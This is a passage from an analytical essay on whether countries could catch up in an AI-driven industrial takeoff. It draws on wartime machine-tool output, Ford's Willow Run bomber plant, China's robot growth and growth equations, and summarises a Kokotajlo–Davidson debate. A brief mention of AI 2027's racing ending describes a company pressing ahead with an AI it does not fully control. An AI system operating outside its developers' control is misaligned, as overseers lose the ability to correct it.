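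To expand so quickly, the United States first had to expand its machine tool industry. Toolmakers sold $450 million worth of machine tools in 1940, three times the normal amount, and $775 million in 1941, according to TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. They expected to reach $1.5 billion in 1942. Actual shipments averaged $100 million a month from April 1942 to June 1943, somewhat below that target. American Machinist reports that the industry made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years.

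Machine-tool output peaked in 1942, two years before arms output, as Binder's model predicts. Mason Britton, who set priorities for machine-tool orders, found that officials were convinced the country needed new plants but generally didn't realize that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

Ristuccia and Tooze conclude that successful mass production took more than accumulating modern machinery. But part of the difference in output per machine reflects wartime conditions. German managers had to cope with bombing, shortages and a workforce that included many half-starved forced labourers, while American factories were safe from attack. The German wartime figures are also uncertain. Ristuccia and Tooze's earlier *The Cutting Edge of Modernity* (2003) found that Germany fell behind in machinery during the war, which would mean that machinery mattered more than their later conclusion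 suggests.

The United States also started from a much stronger position than the machine count suggests. Its economy was more than twice as large as Germany's, and it had idle factories and millions of unemployed workers. Its metalworking output in 1938 was only 61 per cent of the 1929 level, so output could grow a lot before factories or workers ran short. If the starting base includes the size of the economy and its idle factories and workers as well as its machines, the country with the larger base won.

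The Soviet Union is harder to fit into that account. Harrison describes its industry as short of capital and at a much lower technical level, yet it made more arms than Germany in 1941, 1942 and 1943. Before the war the Soviet government had placed defence orders with factories throughout civilian industry, so many of them could convert at once. It also spent perhaps 20 per cent of national income on defence in 1940. Hitler expected a short war and ordered large cuts in German arms production in September 1941. Germany's arms output later tripled, which the Bombing Survey took as a sign of how little industry the government had mobilised until then.

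### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

American car makers supplied much of the extra output, but converting to a complex new product took them years. William Knudsen, a former car executive who led American war production, expected getting the tools in place to take 18 months and reaching peak output to take another 18, according to Quigley. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which made B-24 bombers, followed that timetable closely.

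Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in the spring of 1941 and aimed to build a bomber an hour. The Ann Arbor District Library dates the start of production to November 1941, and the plant finished its first bomber ten months later. By March 1944 it was making one every 63 minutes, according to the Henry Ford museum's page *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. Ford therefore took about 17 months from groundbreaking to finish the first bomber and another 18 to reach the planned pace.

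| Period | Bombers built | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 56 | 5 |
| January–April 1943 | 349 | 87 |
| May 1943–early September 1944 | about 5,600 | about 340 |
| September 1944–May 1945 | 2,685 | about 320 |

Ford built 37 bombers in January 1943 and 146 in April, counting those shipped as kits for other companies to assemble, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Most of the delay came before the plant worked properly, and output then rose very fast.

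Willow Run needed a new building, airfield, tools and workforce, and very little of it was converted from a car factory. Its 2.5 million square feet of usable floor gave it more room for making aircraft than Boeing, Douglas and Consolidated had combined. Ford's main contribution from the car business was its managers, engineers and production methods.

Those methods caused trouble at first. Ford set up its assembly line for one fixed design, as it would for a car, but the bomber's design kept changing, and every change required slow, expensive alterations to the line. Critics nicknamed the plant "Will it Run". Robot makers in a physical takeoff could face the same problem if they kept changing their designs.

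Factories converted more easily to simpler products. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, explains that military trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted factories, while aircraft and tanks needed new government-funded plants as well as existing ones. An old factory is therefore most valuable when the new product resembles the one it already makes.

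### How China overtook Japan in industrial robots

Japan dominated the use of industrial robots in the 1980s and 1990s. The table gives the approximate number each country installed in selected years, based on IFR counts. Japan's figures for 1997 and 2000 include some simpler machines that the IFR later left out.

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 43,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 | under 1,000 |
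| 2000 | 47,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 400 |
| 2010 | 22,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| 2013 | 25,000 | 24,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |
| 2015 | 35,000 | 27,500 | 20,000 | 69,000 |
| 2020 | 39,000 | 31,000 | 22,000 | 168,000 |
| 2025 | 36,000 | 38,500 | under 25,000 | 354,000 |

In 2000 Japan installed more than a hundred robots for every one installed in China. China became the largest buyer of robots in 2013 and has remained so since. It passed Japan in the number of robots in use slightly later. In 2010 Japan had about 308,000 in use and China about 52,000. By 2016 China had around 340,000, while Japan's stock had fallen below 290,000. China erased Japan's sixfold lead in six years by doubling its stock roughly every two years.

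Japan's large stock of robots did little to produce further growth because a robot that welds cars does not create a need for more robots. Companies buy robots when they have more to produce or want to replace workers. Japanese manufacturers had less reason to expand at home after the boom of the 1980s ended, and many built new factories abroad. Japan installed fewer robots in 2025 than in 2000.

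China took the lead mainly because its factories needed robots. Its car and electronics industries were growing fast, and their large production runs make it easier to recover the cost of automation. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also point to rising wages and an ageing population. This demand persisted afterwards. Between 2019 and 2024, installations grew by 16 per cent a year in electronics and 13 per cent a year in the car industry.

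Foreign robot makers let China meet that demand before it had a strong robot industry of its own. In the mid-2010s, when China was overtaking Japan, it still imported nearly three-quarters of its robots from established makers, many of them Japanese. Some of these makers opened factories in China and developed local suppliers of parts. Chinese robot makers later used the same suppliers and improved on them.

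Robot subsidies probably came too late to explain how China became the largest market. Chinese leaders began calling for robots to be given priority around 2014, when Guangzhou introduced its subsidy for buyers, and Tianjin followed with discounts for first-time buyers in 2018. China was already the largest market by then. Earlier support for car and electronics plants may have increased demand indirectly, and the later subsidies probably helped China extend its lead and build up its own robot makers. The government has since become more ambitious, announcing a fund in March 2025 that aims to direct $137 billion into AI and robotics start-ups over 20 years.

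China became the leading user of robots well before it could supply most of them itself. In 2020, seven years after China became the largest buyer, Chinese makers still supplied less than a third of its new robots. They took over much of the market only later. Japan lost its lead in using robots but kept much of its strength in making them and their parts.

### How far the lessons carry over

Both races suggest that a lead in machines can disappear within a few years if the other country expands faster, and that machine counts often omit the most useful parts of a starting base. The United States had spare workers, a large economy and toolmakers who could multiply their output. China had millions of factory jobs to automate and customers for what the factories made. China now has most of these advantages, including far more factory workers and a larger machine-tool industry than its rivals,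 so Japan's loss of its lead is weaker evidence than it might seem that they can catch up.

Japan's robots, however, could not produce a larger robot industry without more workers, customers and investment. In a physical takeoff, a larger stock of robots would directly increase the number of machines a country could build the next year, so in this respect the historical record probably understates the value of a head start.

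The United States also caught up partly by putting unemployed people to work and running old machines for more hours, each of which it could do only once. Two fully automated economies would both run their machines nearly all the time, so the one behind would instead need better methods, a more suitable mix of machines or a higher rate of investment. Before full automation, however, a country could still gain ground by being sooner to use AI to find unused capacity in existing factories, which could be a good deal.

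A rival's chance of catching up also depends on how fast the leader grows. American metalworking output doubled about every two years at the height of the war, and China's robot stock doubled about as fast when it was overtaking Japan's. At that pace, companies and governments had time to notice that they were falling behind, build factories and train people. If a leading country's industry doubled every year or faster, its output would grow at least eightfold while a rival went through Knudsen's three years of preparation.

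Latecomers could also learn from the leaders and buy from them. Richter's *Technology and Knowledge Transfer in the Machine Tool Industry* describes an intense exchange of machinery designs and knowledge between the United States and Germany from 1870 to 1930, and German toolmakers copied many American machines. China bought most of its early robots from abroad. A country that fell behind in a physical takeoff might not have that option, because the leader could keep its best machines for its own expansion or refuse to export them. Catching up would then depend much more on the machines the country and its allies could already make.

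## How many years is a larger starting base worth?

Suppose industry doubles every year in two countries, and one of them starts with three times as many machines. The smaller country reaches the larger one's starting level after about 1.6 years. If industry doubled every four years instead, the smaller country would take about 6.3 years. A larger base is therefore worth more years when industry grows more slowly. Its value also depends on whether the smaller country can grow faster than the larger one, and on whether growth speeds up as industry expands. The calculations for each case illustrate how assumptions about growth translate into years, and don't forecast how far ahead a real country would be.

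### If both countries grow equally fast

A stock that grows steadily at rate g is e^(gt) times as large after t years, where e is about 2.718. Country B starts with h times as many machines as Country A. A reaches B's starting level once its own stock has grown h-fold:

e^(gt) = h

t = ln(h) ÷ g

The natural logarithm, ln(h), is the power to which e must be raised to give h. For yearly doubling, g is 0.69. Since ln(3) is 1.10, a threefold lead is worth 1.10 ÷ 0.69 = 1.6 years. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because 1.6 doublings multiply the base by about 3.

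| B's lead | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 4 years | Every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 1 year | 4 years | 30 years |
| 3 times | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 6.3 years | 48 years |
| 8 times | 1.5 years | 3 years | 12 years | 90 years |

The last column is close to ordinary economic growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson notes that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and uses the eightfold gap between the American and British economies as an example. A gap that size is worth 90 years of growth at the historical pace, but only three years if both economies double every year.

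A lead worth fewer years can be just as useful. Whatever growth rate they share, B always has eight times as many machines as A and could use them to make eight times as many drones or power stations. But when growth is faster, A reaches B's current capacity much sooner.

### Which of China's leads to count

According to the IFR, China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. If the starting base doubled every year, a ninefold lead would be worth 3.2 years. That ratio overstates China's lead in useful capital because installations are only one year's purchases, and American factories still have the robots they bought earlier. The table converts some of China's other leads into years in the same way.

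| | China relative to the United States | Lead if industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 times | 3.2 years |
| Robots at work | 5 to 6 times | 2.3–2.6 years |
| Machine tools made | 3 to 4 times | 1.6–2.0 years |
| Electricity generated | 2.3 times | 1.2 years |
| Crude steel | 13 times | 3.7 years |
| Workers in machinery industries | 13 times | 3.7 years |

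A growing industry needs all of these in certain proportions, and extra steel can't make up for a shortage of machine tools. If machine tools and electricity limit growth, China's lead would be worth one to two years. It could be worth more, because China also adds about nine times as much generating capacity a year and might end its electricity shortage sooner.

The formula also assumes that both countries already have the fastest-growing mix of industries. At the start they wouldn't, so a lead would be worth more years. In the fastest case of Binder's transition model, the United States needs 3.8 years to quadruple its energy output. A country with the same mix of industries but a quarter of the capacity would therefore need 3.8 years to reach America's starting level. Once both countries had moved to the fastest-growing mix, quadrupling would take only about two years, so the smaller country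 would be about two years behind, although it would still have a quarter of the capacity.

### If the smaller country grows faster

When the growth rates differ, A catches up once its extra growth has cancelled B's larger start:

e^(gA × t) = h × e^(gB × t)

t = ln(h) ÷ (gA − gB)

If B starts with four times as many machines as A and grows at 0.7 a year while A grows at 1.2, A catches up in ln 4 ÷ 0.5 = 2.8 years. Both rates are within Binder's range of estimates for a fully automated economy. By then B's stock of machines has grown sevenfold and A's has grown 28-fold.

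The catch-up time is very sensitive to the difference in growth rates. If A grew at only 0.8 a year, it would need almost 14 years to catch up. A would also have to keep growing faster than B the whole time. If A grew at 1.2 for one year and B then copied its methods, B's lead would fall from fourfold to 2.4-fold and stay there.

A country could grow faster by consuming less. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equally large countries whose economies could each grow at 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does, but the other reinvests only half and grows at about 0.4. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. At those rates, a country that reinvested everything could catch up in 3.5 years with one that started four times as large and reinvested half.

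Better technology helps less than one might expect, because factories take time to build. Binder illustrates this in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* with an economy that has a single kind of capital. Each unit of capital produces *a* units of new capital a year, but these start work only after a delay of D years. The growth rate then has to satisfy:

g = a × e^(−gD)

With no delay, g equals *a*. With a delay, each year's new capital comes from the smaller economy that existed D years earlier. The next table applies the formula to two countries, one with machines twice as productive as the other's.

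| | No delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of B (a = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Growth rate of A (a = 1.6) | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Time for A to close a fourfold gap | 1.7 years | 3.6 years |

The half-year delay more than doubles the time A needs to catch up. Even machines ten times as productive as B's would raise A's growth rate only to 2.4, about four times B's rate. A would gain more by also building faster. If it kept its twofold productivity advantage and cut its own delay to three months, it would catch up in 2.3 years.

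A could also start sooner. If A starts d years before B, its stock grows by a factor of e^(gd) before B's begins to grow, which cancels B's lead when d equals ln(h) ÷ g. With yearly doubling, a country with a quarter of the machines would catch up by starting two years earlier. A one-year delay in using AI would therefore set a country back as much as losing half its machines, provided that the country without the delay had the AI and robots to grow at full speed.

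### How much time today's robots save

Comparing countries does not show how much sooner an automated industry could grow because the world already has 5 million industrial robots. Binder's simpler model can give an estimate. In it, investors use part of the ordinary economy's output to build up a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes:

dK/dt = gK + iY

K is the value of the automated sector's capital, and dK/dt is the rate at which it grows. The sector adds gK a year by reproducing itself. Y is the yearly output of the ordinary economy, and i is the share that investors put into the automated sector. If the sector starts with nothing, the solution is:

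K(t) = (iY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

To check this, differentiate it. The result is iY × e^(gt), which is also what gK + iY comes to.

If the sector starts with capital K0 instead of nothing, it skips the time it would have needed to build that much. Setting K(t) equal to K0 gives:

time saved = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gK0 ÷ (iY))

The IFR's *Press Releases* put the yearly market for new industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, which works out to about $31,000 each, so replacing 5 million would cost about $155 billion. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year. Binder's central growth rate is 0.56 with plants running as they do now, and 0.55 is close enough for this purpose.

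Binder treats 13 per cent as roughly the most that investors could divert, because that is the share of American output that goes into buildings, equipment and housing. At that share:

gK0 ÷ (iY) = 0.55 × $0.155 trillion ÷ (0.13 × $115 trillion) = 0.0057

time saved = ln(1.0057) ÷ 0.55 = 0.010 years, or about four days

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller investment shares and for China and the United States separately. It assumes 2.3 million robots and $19 trillion of yearly output in China, and 410,000 robots and $29 trillion in the United States.

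| Share of output invested | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1% | 7 weeks | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1 year | 2 years | 5 months |

Existing robots matter more when investors commit little money. If investors put 13 per cent of world output, or $15 trillion a year, into automated industry, they would match the value of all the world's existing robots within a week. At 0.1 per cent, or $115 billion a year, this would take about a year, even with the sector's own growth. China's extra robots would be worth nine days at the higher rate and about 20 months at the lower one. Heavy investment seems more likely once investors believe that the technology works, because a physical takeoff would promise very high returns, but existing robots could matter more before then.

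### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only the value of the bare arms. If complete installations cost three times as much as the arms alone, the world's robot installations would save 11 days at the high investment share and 2.1 years at the low one.

American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of capital, over 400 times the value of the country's robots. If all of it could join the automated sector on the first day, it would save about a year even at the 13 per cent share, while the robots alone would save about a day. In practice it would save less, because many factories make food, paper or medicines, and most would need robots before they could run without people. Still, the comparison suggests that any years saved by a larger industrial base would come mostly from factories and machine tools.

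The model also assumes that industry can supply whatever investors are willing to pay for. Thirteen per cent of world output would buy nearly 500 million robots a year at $31,000 each, about 800 times as many as factories installed in 2025. Robot makers couldn't deliver close to that many, so prices would rise steeply. Valuing existing robots at today's prices therefore understates how long it would take to replace them.

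Counting robots instead of dollars avoids that problem. Suppose the world had today's robot factories but no robots at work. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of robot arms would double every 10 to 20 months after a jump in demand. At that rate, starting from 603,000 robots a year, the factories would need 2.5 to 3.6 years to make 5 million. Replacing only the 1.5 to 2 million arms that engineers could most easily adapt to other work would take 1.3 to 2.1 years.

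The existing robot arms would save that much time only if a shortage of arms were holding back growth. If machine tools or electricity ran short first, an extra million arms would save very little time. Since robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, arms seem unlikely to be the main shortage for long. The existing arms could matter most in the first year or two, before new robot factories opened.

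### If growth speeds up

With constant growth, B's lead over A stays at the same ratio. If growth speeds up as industry expands, the ratio rises. Davidson illustrates this for Forethought with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output. Its growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is its current output and k is a constant, so a country with four times the output has four times the growth rate. The table uses k = 0.001 and starting outputs of 100 for country A and 400 for country B.

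| Years from the start | Country A | Country B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 4 times |
| 1 | 111 | 667 | 6 times |
| 2 | 125 | 2,000 | 16 times |
| 2.4 | 132 | 10,000 | 76 times |

A reaches B's starting output after 7.5 years and then follows the same path that B took, so it stays 7.5 years behind. As growth speeds up, the ratio of B's output to A's increases, whereas it would stay the same with a constant growth rate.

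The equation gives B infinite output after 2.5 years, which is impossible, so it can describe only part of a real expansion. It also leaves out trade and learning between countries, either of which would bring the two growth rates closer together.

Davidson's equation is at the fast end of his own estimates. If doubling output doubles the growth rate, each doubling of robots takes half as long as the one before. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If that took three doublings, and A's first doubling took a year, B's fourfold lead would grow to almost sevenfold after one year and about twentyfold after two. If it took five, B's lead would grow to about fivefold after one year and sevenfold after two, giving A more time to respond.

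Construction time would eventually slow the acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the mathematics of AI systems that design better AI systems, focusing on how long each round of improvement takes (the generation time). If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, and output can't become infinite by any particular date. But growth can still speed up if each round increases output by a larger percentage than the last.

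In industry, a round includes building a factory and installing its machines, which takes about six months at best today. Growth could therefore follow a curve like Davidson's at first, then fall behind it as doubling times approached construction times. B would still pull away from A, but less sharply than in the last rows of the table.

### Which kind of growth is more likely?

Machines that copy themselves with unchanged technology naturally multiply at a constant rate. Binder's calculations assume this, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that an economy with fixed production methods approaches the same growth rate whatever mix of industries it starts with. A country with a larger base would then stay ahead in size but have no lasting advantage in growth rate.

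The case for accelerating growth rests on improving technology. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for instance, describes an economy in which output equals capital multiplied by its productivity. Firms collect data as they produce and use it to automate more tasks, which raises productivity. If each extra machine also makes the other machines more productive, growth speeds up. But the benefit of extra data may shrink steeply, in which case growth may speed up very little.

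Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how costs fall with experience. For the economy as a whole, they cite an estimate that experience must double three times before costs halve. Estimates range from one doubling to ten for chemicals, and from one to 2.5 for computer hardware. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy figures for robots.

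Learning curves probably overstate how much growth would speed up in an automated economy. Past cost reductions came partly from saving labour, which would matter little once robots did the work cheaply. Growth would speed up only if industry needed less machinery or material per unit of output. American industry has needed more since 1947, which is why Binder's growth rate for it has more than halved.

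That record is not decisive either, because companies saved labour when it was expensive. In an automated economy, machines and construction time would be scarce, so AI engineers would have good reason to economise on both. Binder's estimate that known methods could raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year suggests that large gains are possible. But switching to known methods would speed up growth only once, whereas Davidson's equation depends on continuing improvements.

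The historical evidence for Davidson's equation is mixed. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, which fits the equation well. In recent history, however, growth has been closer to constant. Growth in the number of industrial robots shows no sign of speeding up either. The number more than doubled in the seven years to 2025, according to the IFR, but at the 2025 pace the next doubling would take slightly longer. The robot figures are weak evidence about a physical takeoff, since robot sales today depend on customers' needs and not on how fast robots can build robots.

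*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the sustained growth in Davidson's equation a strong assumption, because frictions and limits usually turn such curves into an S shape long before they become vertical. If growth followed an S shape, B's lead would widen for a time and could then shrink as B reached the limits first. How much it widened would depend on how many doublings came before the limits.

For the first few years, ln(h) ÷ g is probably the better guide, with an allowance for the slow first doubling, because factories would still be using mostly existing designs and learning would have had little time to raise the growth rate. The first doubling might take four years, the second two, and the third between one and two, in line with Binder's figures for energy output. If it took three doublings for growth to accelerate, a country that was behind would then have at least seven years before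 its rival's growth rate could double.

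## Can a lead in AI outweigh a lead in factories?

American companies have the strongest AI models, while China has far more robots, machine tools and factory workers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks a six-month lead in AI could let even a small country outgrow the rest of the world. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, thinks rivals would more likely catch up in AI before the leader could build enough machines. If industry took a year or more to double, Davidson would probably be right, unless the leader could keep its best AI from its rivals for at least two years.

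### How six months could be enough

Kokotajlo's argument starts from a very fast software loop. If AI made research 100 times faster, six months would yield roughly 50 years of progress. He compares the result to a war between Israel's armed forces and America's from 50 years earlier, which Israel could win despite being smaller.

The country leading in AI would also need machines. Suppose Israel had superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every kind of mental work, six months before the United States. Its AI could earn huge sums from new drugs, films, software and consulting. Israel would spend the money on minerals and other materials from abroad and convert its factories to make cheap, capable robots. By the time American companies began converting their own factories, Israel would already be making much better robots in large numbers. Kokotajlo admits this case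 is unlikely, because the United States has so much more computing power that it would soon catch up in AI.

Israel could manage with few factories in this example because it could buy what other countries' factories make. But it would depend on those suppliers most at the start, when an embargo would do the most harm. Kokotajlo assumes that nobody embargoes or attacks Israel.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with Kokotajlo as lead author, describes a robot build-up and gives dates for it. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads in AI, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, follows closely. In one ending, OpenBrain races ahead with an AI it doesn't fully control. In the other, it first slows down to build a safer AI.

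| | Racing ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special zones for robot factories | during 2028 | from February 2028 |
| One million robots a month | end of 2028 | expected by mid-2028 |

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* bases its first estimate of robot output on car production. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, buys a tenth of the car plants and expects to make 100,000 robots a month. Denain and Rivière likewise estimate that a factory can make about as many humanoids as cars in the same space. By that measure, making a million robots a month would take about as much space as the whole American car industry. However, *AI 2027* also counts vehicles and fixed assembly equipment as robots.

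The speed is harder to believe than the quantity. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, slightly more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière think plausible about three years after a jump in demand. In the slowdown ending, production reaches that rate in about five months. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AI guides every worker through a camera and tracks every supplier's deliveries, making factory conversion about five times as fast as in the Second World War. Ford needed 35 months to bring its bomber plant to full production, and a fifth of that is seven months, so the five-month timeline roughly fits the assumption.

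But no historical case tests the factor of five. Both suppliers and assembly plants would have to speed up. Even if only a quarter of the 12 million machines were humanoids, those humanoids would need six times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes.

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, the zones would double their output about once a year if they had to supply themselves. They grow faster at first because they can buy materials and old equipment from the rest of the economy. To support yearly doubling, *AI 2027* compares the annual output of Tesla's Shanghai plant, 1.5 million tonnes of cars, with the plant's own weight, which is probably less than a million tonnes. That comparison leaves out the steelworks, mines and parts makers that supply the plant, so it overstates how fast industry can copy itself.

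### Why companies might build the robots abroad

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that AI will be most valuable when companies combine it with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI might direct German workers in German factories to make new kinds of robot. Those robots would build more robots nearby, so each generation would be distributed around the world much like the last. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a large lead in AI.

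The American government could forbid its companies to sell AI abroad, but that would cost them much of their revenue, and foreign factories might turn to Chinese AI. Davidson's argument also fits the current distribution of industrial robots. The United States has only about 8 per cent of the world's total, so a ban would cut American AI companies off from most of the machines they could work with.

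Schmidt and Xu (2026), in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, make a case for China that doesn't depend on AGI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They write that the cost of robot hardware has fallen by more than half, thanks largely to China's electric-car industry. China also has about 70 per cent of the world market for lidar, the laser sensors that many robots use to measure distance. Like Zhang, they expect the country that deploys robots faster to get better data.

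Schmidt and Xu also see weaknesses in China's position. More than 150 Chinese start-ups were making humanoids in 2025, which they consider wasteful, and many of the robots can't do skilled work reliably. China still imports some of the best servo motors. American companies lead in chips, simulation software and basic research, and might win with better software on fewer robots. That is plausible while robots are unreliable, because even a million robots that can't do a job add little to output. Once the software works, the number of robots would matter much more.

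More factories could also lead to better AI. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the best AI can program better than any person but is still about 18 months from superintelligence, and it needs a lot of new data to improve. China takes the lead and reaches superintelligence first because it makes more robots, which help it build more computing capacity, and because it uses AI more widely. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows why the country with more factories would benefit if AI were slow to improve its own software. Industry would have time to produce chips and build data centres, although advanced chip plants depend on equipment that China can't yet easily replace.

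In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (January 2026), Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in a physical takeoff, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race. Such a government might be able to hold down consumption, order factories to convert and override local objections to new power stations. The higher investment alone could make its industry grow much faster. Democracies can do some of this in an emergency, as the United States did in the Second World War, but they might not treat a physical takeoff as an emergency until a rival was already ahead.

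### Could rivals copy the leader's technology?

Davidson's biggest doubt about whether one country could outgrow the rest is that the others could copy its technology. His essay for Forethought gives several examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how the model's results improved with more computing, which made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also take apart a chip, a phone or a robot. To prevent copying, a government would have to block many sales that its own companies wanted to make.

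Kokotajlo replied online that spying, leaks and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI would do the secret research and no employee would know enough to give it away.

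Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. It then became clear that Davidson was assuming Germany, for example, would have powerful AI of its own or could rent it from American companies, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leading country would have superintelligence.

Kokotajlo then considered a rival whose AI was six months behind. Based on *AI 2027*, he estimated that when the leader's AI made progress 100 times as fast, the rival's AI would still be worse at research than the best people. Davidson largely accepted this, and compared a six-month lead at that speed to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much cleverer. He agreed that copying might then be too slow for Germany to catch up with Chinese AI.

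The case for copying therefore depends on rivals having nearly equal AI. If they do, copying would most help countries with large industries, because they could put a new design into production quickly. China might get the plans for a better robot several months late and still build more of the robots than the United States, provided that its machine tools were precise enough.

Rivals' ability to rent good AI would depend on who sold it. If several American companies had equally good models, competition for customers would make it hard for them to refuse a German firm that wanted to copy an American robot. A company with a monopoly on AI might also sell to that firm, unless the monopolist made robots itself and so had good reason to stop the copying. Davidson concluded that a single company might pull ahead, but that the United States as a whole would do so only if its government heavily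 restricted trade.

### Who would keep the gains?

The AI leader would also need help from companies that are hard to replace. One is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson expected ASML to demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the second-best AI company instead.

Kokotajlo thought that superintelligent AI would find a way around ASML. The AI company could steal ASML's data, buy the business or hire away its staff. It could also pay ASML's suppliers to work for it and build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson doubted this, since ASML keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. ASML also built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so a newcomer would need many months even with much better AI. He thought Kokotajlo's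 best argument was that the leader might use sabotage to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, in which case ASML would gain nothing by waiting.

Kokotajlo considers ASML an unusual case because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many more suppliers. Steel does, but rare-earth magnets and strain-wave reducers have fewer, and they come mostly from China and Japan. The owners of the factories that make these parts could bargain for a share of the gains, and China's government could bargain on behalf of a whole industry.

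Governments could also tax foreign companies' production in their countries. If American companies made robots in Germany, for example, the output would be part of the German economy and Germany could tax it. Kokotajlo compared such factories to the mines, plantations and railways that European colonisers built on other continents, often through peaceful trade. He accepted that Germany would receive a lot of money, but doubted that it could buy much of importance with it if the leader kept the best AI and machines for itself. The comparison fits countries that depend on the leader for both AI and defence. It fits China less well, because China has its own AI companies and could take over foreign-owned factories if relations broke down.

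### Would the lead in AI last long enough?

Davidson thinks the software loop will eventually slow down as AI runs out of easy improvements. A country six months behind would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, while the physical takeoff might continue for years. Kokotajlo expects the software loop and the physical takeoff to overlap. By the time rivals had comparable AI, he thinks, the leader could have more than half of the world's most useful machines and could stop trading with everyone else. Davidson agreed that this would be enough to win, but wasn't convinced that machines could multiply so quickly.

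The table shows how much the leader's industry would grow before its rival caught up in AI. It assumes that the leader's industry starts growing at once and the rival's doesn't grow at all, which favours the leader.

| Time for industry to double | 4-month lead in AI | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
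| 3 months | 2.5 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times | 512 times |

China makes three to four times as many machine tools as the United States by value. To close that gap during a six-month lead in AI, American industry would have to double about every three months. A country with 0.5 per cent of the world's machines, roughly Israel's share of world output, would have to increase its stock about 200-fold to match the rest of the world combined. Doing so in the same six months would mean doubling every three to four weeks, although buying machines abroad would reduce the number of doublings needed.

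Construction times make such growth unlikely at first. Even in China, a six-month lead would usually be over before the first new factory opened. The leader would have to rely on converting existing plants, which again favours a country that already has many. Very small machines might avoid this limit. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agreed it was above 5 per cent.

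In the same essay for Forethought, Davidson works through the more extreme case of a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

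With yearly doubling, the company would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI.

After the exchange with Kokotajlo, he decided that he had started his timeline too early. By the end of the software loop, the company would have much better AI and more time to test robots. He would still bet against a company succeeding with a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, but he now finds it more plausible if that capital doubled every month at first and then faster. If it only kept doubling every month, it would reach just $16 trillion in six months.

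One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects industry to respond far more slowly, estimating that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He notes that Waymo has working driverless cars but will need years to expand to most taxis. At that pace, a six-month lead in AI would hardly affect who had more robots in the end. The estimate may be too pessimistic for a physical takeoff, because Waymo doesn't have AI that can run factories. But permits and public resistance could cause delays in either case.

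### Would the leader need trading partners?

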